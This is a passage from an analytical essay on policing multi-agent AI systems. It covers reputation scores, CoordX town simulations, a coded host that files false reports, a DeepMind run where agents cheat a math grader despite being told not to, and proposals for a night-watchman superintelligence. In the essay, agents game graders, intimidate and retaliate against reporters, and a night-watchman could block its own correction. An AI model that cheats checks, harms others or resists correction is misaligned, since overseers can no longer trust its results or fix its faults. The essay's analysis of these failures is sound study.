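| 4 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

An agent that lies half the time keeps a middling score under the simple formula, but loses nearly all its influence when penalties escalate.

The best method wrongly removed half as many good agents as removal on any report did, while removing the same share of bad agents. The version with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. The simple score clearly beat it in the fishing setting with the specially trained bad agents. Those agents mostly reported honestly, so the harsher penalties probably fell mainly on honest mistakes.

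These gains come from a population in which half the agents are bad. Suppose a method removes 80% of bad agents and 10% of good ones. In a population split evenly between the two, 89% of its removals would be correct. If only 1% of agents were bad, about 7% of its removals would be correct. A real network with few bad agents would also have fewer malicious reports, so it would probably remove good agents less often than this example assumes, but nobody has measured by how much.

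The score also measures how often a reporter agrees with the checker, which is different from honesty. Suppose an agent that works for a small community reports a coded insult that the checker does not recognize. The agent's score drops from 0.67 to 0.33, and it needs six accepted reports to recover, while reporters that overlook the same things as the checker keep their influence.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a voting system for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. An agent loses reputation if it votes against the final decision. In a simulation with 100 agents, some of them unreliable, 83% of the contributions the system accepted were good, compared with 79% under majority voting. But the system carries a similar risk, because if most voters share a value judgment, dissenters gradually lose the votes they would need to challenge it. Johnson warns that agents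 built on the same model tend to make the same errors, so a large majority may represent little more than one opinion.

### The CoordX simulations

The company CoordX tested punishment directly in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which simulated a town of ten agents that could work, talk and vote, and also punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings. Every agent ran on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, because Grok agents had been the most violent in another company's earlier simulation. The researchers designed the technology they were testing, which keeps a signed record of every action and can block forbidden ones. They published their hypotheses in advance and reported all 79 main runs, which makes it harder to pick favorable results but does not remove their interest in the outcome.

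In one study, agents could report a crime from anywhere in town. The system upheld 42% of reports when proof depended on witnesses and 92% when it had a signed record. With the signed record, crimes also fell from 154 to 118 over five runs.

Punishment did not stop the main offender. An agent called Anchor, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them. Crimes by the other nine agents fell from 28 to 11 with the signed record. The record may have deterred them, but so may the statement in their instructions that the system would always prove a reported crime.

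This is weak evidence that punishment cannot deter AI agents, because the gain from a crime still exceeded the expected penalty. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. The agents reported about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been only about 69 points. They would have had to report 38% of crimes for it to match the gain. Anchor also had instructions to seek conflict, which a sanction did not change.

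Prevention worked much better. When the software blocked all four crime tools, no agent committed a crime in any run. Blocking a tool requires no interpretation because the software only checks which tool an agent is calling. That check cannot identify insulting or misleading messages, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could still insult or mislead in permitted messages. Similarly, software can limit an account to 100 messages an hour without anyone judging their content, but someone has to decide whether the messages are abusive. Even clear limits can have gaps. When the software allowed a fixed number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching.

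### A host that cheats

In the last CoordX study, the agents belonged to three organizations, one of which hosted the platform. The researchers wrote code that made the host cheat, so its cheating did not come from a model. The host let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports of intimidation against the other two organizations' agents.

The host upheld all 55 of its own false reports and none of the 42 complaints against its agents, which committed 71 crimes. The same tactics failed when the other organizations had to confirm each action and report against their own records. The researchers recognize that these results follow almost directly from the design. The results show what a dishonest host could do but don't measure how often real hosts cheat. An honest host with an ordinary central log prevented crime just as well as the shared record did.

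The host's log would also mislead an auditor. It recorded innocent agents as proven guilty of intimidation in 55 cases and listed none of the 71 real crimes. A host could use the same pretext to exclude agents for their owners' opinions, and its records would look like ordinary enforcement.

Agents of the two honest organizations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the researchers had expected them to stop once their reports had no effect. No agent proposed removing an agent of the cheating organization, although they could have. By contrast, the people whom Meta suspended went to newspapers, senators and courts. Agents like these would keep filing complaints, so their owners or an outside auditor would have to notice that the enforcer was cheating.

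### Objectors without powers

In a Google DeepMind experiment, agents had the opposite problem. They recognized wrongdoing but could do nothing about it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in issue 472 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. About an hour in, one agent found a way to cheat. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

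Nine agents cheated readily and five more cheated after hesitating. Another 24 refused and protested, while 62 never noticed. The objectors warned others, filed bug reports and demanded that the organizers strip the cheats of credit, and one went on strike. None of this stopped the cheating, because the agents had no way to dispute a result, remove a false solution or penalize the agent that submitted it. They could write to the organizers, but nobody was reading the messages at the time.

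DeepMind's researchers call for "graduated sanctioning and conflict-resolution". Graduated sanctions start mild and become harsher if the offender persists, an idea Johnson traces to Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources. The case for starting mild is strong here. Some agents concluded the ban on cheating was a bluff because the automatic grader kept accepting dishonest solutions, while others cheated but also reported the flaw and suggested repairs. Deleting the false solutions would have corrected the results without losing these agents. Giving all 100 agents the power to remove one another would have been riskier, since the cheats could have used it against the objectors.

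Graduated sanctions for agents remain largely untested. Many agents do not remember earlier sessions, so a warning may teach them nothing. Johnson therefore proposes that the software restrict a sanctioned agent's access and that the system distinguish malfunctions from hostile behavior. But no agent in the simulation triggered these sanctions. An owner can also replace a banned agent with a new one much more easily than a person can rebuild a reputation.

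### What short runs can show about drift

The experiments were short. Ye and Steinhardt ran theirs for 15 rounds, the CoordX town ran for two or three simulated days, and DeepMind's agents finished in under an hour and a half. Failures that appear this quickly deserve attention because a real system could fail in the same way on its first day. The lack of slower failures is only weak evidence that a longer run would avoid them.

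These studies could hardly have shown a rule widening slowly, as happened in Levari's experiments on people. Ye and Steinhardt kept the written rules and the judging model fixed, and each agent saw only its last five rounds. In the CoordX town, each crime was defined as the use of a particular tool, so "intimidation" could not come to include rudeness. Moltbook's operators did change the rules on a live network, but they did so deliberately, and the data cover only 40 days.

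Researchers could test for drift with much the same simulations. They could reduce the share of badly behaved agents from half to 1%, retrain the checker on its own past decisions, and have it judge the same borderline cases at the start and the end. Including agents that behaved alike but expressed opposite views would show whether any widening of what the checker flags affected one side more.

### Proposals for a night-watchman AI

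The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "night-watchman state" for a government that protects people from violence and theft, enforces contracts and does nothing else. Two recent proposals would give a similar role to an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 forum essay by an AI alignment researcher, imagines the United States and China racing to build a superintelligent AI as the risk of war grows. The two countries agree to build one together and limit it to keeping the peace, which gives humanity time to settle larger questions. The essay assumes that developers know how to make the system follow its instructions.

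The second, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), is about settling other stars. A colony might find a way to destroy the universe, cause suffering on a vast scale or waste resources in a race to claim territory. News of this could take millions of years to reach a neighboring galaxy, so punishment would come too late. Every probe would therefore carry an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that stays more powerful than anyone in the colony and prevents such acts.

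Both proposals depend on a narrow mandate, meant to make the system acceptable to people who disagree about almost everything else. Choosing any mandate is a value judgment, but people can make it openly and in advance. The mandate passes a harder test if people with opposed values, given the same facts, would agree on whether it covers a particular act.

| Ground for intervention | Proposed in | Would people with opposed values apply it alike? |
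|---|---|---|
| Launching a probe without a night-watchman | Forethought | Yes |
| Destroying the universe | Forethought | Mostly, though they may disagree on how small a risk is acceptable |
| Releasing a deadly virus | Essay | Mostly |
| Building a rival ASI | Both | Partly; they can measure its power, but not easily whether it is safe |
| Disabling or altering the night-watchman | Both | For sabotage, yes; for a political campaign against it, no |
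| Invading a country | Essay | Not where they dispute what counts as a country |
| Genocide | Essay | In clear cases, but often not while it is unfolding |
| Violating property rights | Forethought | Only once they agree on who owns what |
| Wasting resources in a race for space | Forethought | Only if the rule sets a numerical limit |
| Breaking a contract (optional) | Forethought | Often, if the contract is precise |
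| Not paying taxes for public goods (possible) | Forethought | On the amount, yes; on what to fund, no |
| Claiming parts of space too early | Essay | No |
| Locking in a bad political system | Essay | No |
| Using underhanded negotiation tactics | Essay | No |
| Causing astronomical suffering | Forethought | No |

Even the ban on invasion leads to disputes. The forum essay suggests that China might demand an exception for Taiwan. A commenter asks what the night-watchman should do if China sends police officers there instead of soldiers, or if a persecuted minority tries to secede from a state that is committing genocide. Blocking foreign help for the minority would protect the persecutors, but allowing it would permit an invasion.

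Enforcing property rights requires first deciding who legitimately owns what. The essay would have the night-watchman stop a country from colonizing a large part of space that it had bought from other countries, because the sellers could not speak for future people or know what they were giving up. That may be right, but it relies on a theory of consent that a libertarian could reject.

The ban on underhanded tactics comes closest to policing speech. In the essay's example, the United States threatens to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Drawing the pictures is lawful in the United States, and how much harm they do depends on religious beliefs that not everyone shares. A critic replied that most negotiation tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change the other side's behavior.

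Defining "astronomical suffering" requires deciding which beings can suffer, how to compare their suffering and whether happiness elsewhere can outweigh it. Forethought describes it as many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, a comparison that already counts animal suffering. AI systems are a harder case. A night-watchman that shared Mustafa Suleyman's view of AI suffering would ignore a colony running trillions of unhappy digital minds, while one with the opposite view might shut down a harmless computing center.

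The grounds that protect the night-watchman itself are easier to define but may be the most dangerous. The system could use them to stop people from correcting any other mistake it made. The essay proposes that changes require a consensus of the major powers, so any one of them could block a correction that suited its rivals.

Other commenters objected to the whole idea. One thought a global monopoly on force was alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. Another doubted the system could be politically neutral, because training a model for one purpose also shapes its other values. In a small example of this, training Ye and Steinhardt's agents on bad advice and insecure code changed how they used reports.

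The commenters also debated surveillance. One proposed AI inspectors that search widely for biological weapons and then erase everything else they have seen, which a human inspector cannot do. Another answered that a promise to search only for weapons is untrustworthy by default, and that later governments would be tempted to use the same powers for other purposes. Erasing an inspector's memory would limit leaks, but it would not stop a government from changing what the inspector searches for.

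Forethought acknowledges several of these problems. A code that is too broad could permanently block moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous groups get around it. Identical night-watchmen could all share one fault, but using many different designs raises the chance that at least one is flawed. If each of 100 independent designs had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one flawed design would be 63%, and a single failure might be enough to destroy everything. Forethought still thinks its plan restricts the future less than the alternatives, such as an AI that makes all important decisions. It also suggests that the night-watchmen could switch themselves off once colonies were too far apart to affect one another, though this would leave suffering unchecked.

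The people who proposed night-watchmen would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that a night-watchman would enforce only the narrow code. They note that no government today deserves such power, because technology built to find terrorists can also find dissidents. Engineers might one day prove that a system blocks every probe that lacks a night-watchman and does nothing more. For suffering, they could at best prove that the system follows a particular definition, and colonies that reject that definition would be living under someone else's values. Dropping suffering from the code would make it much narrower but leave out one of the three dangers the proposal is meant to prevent.
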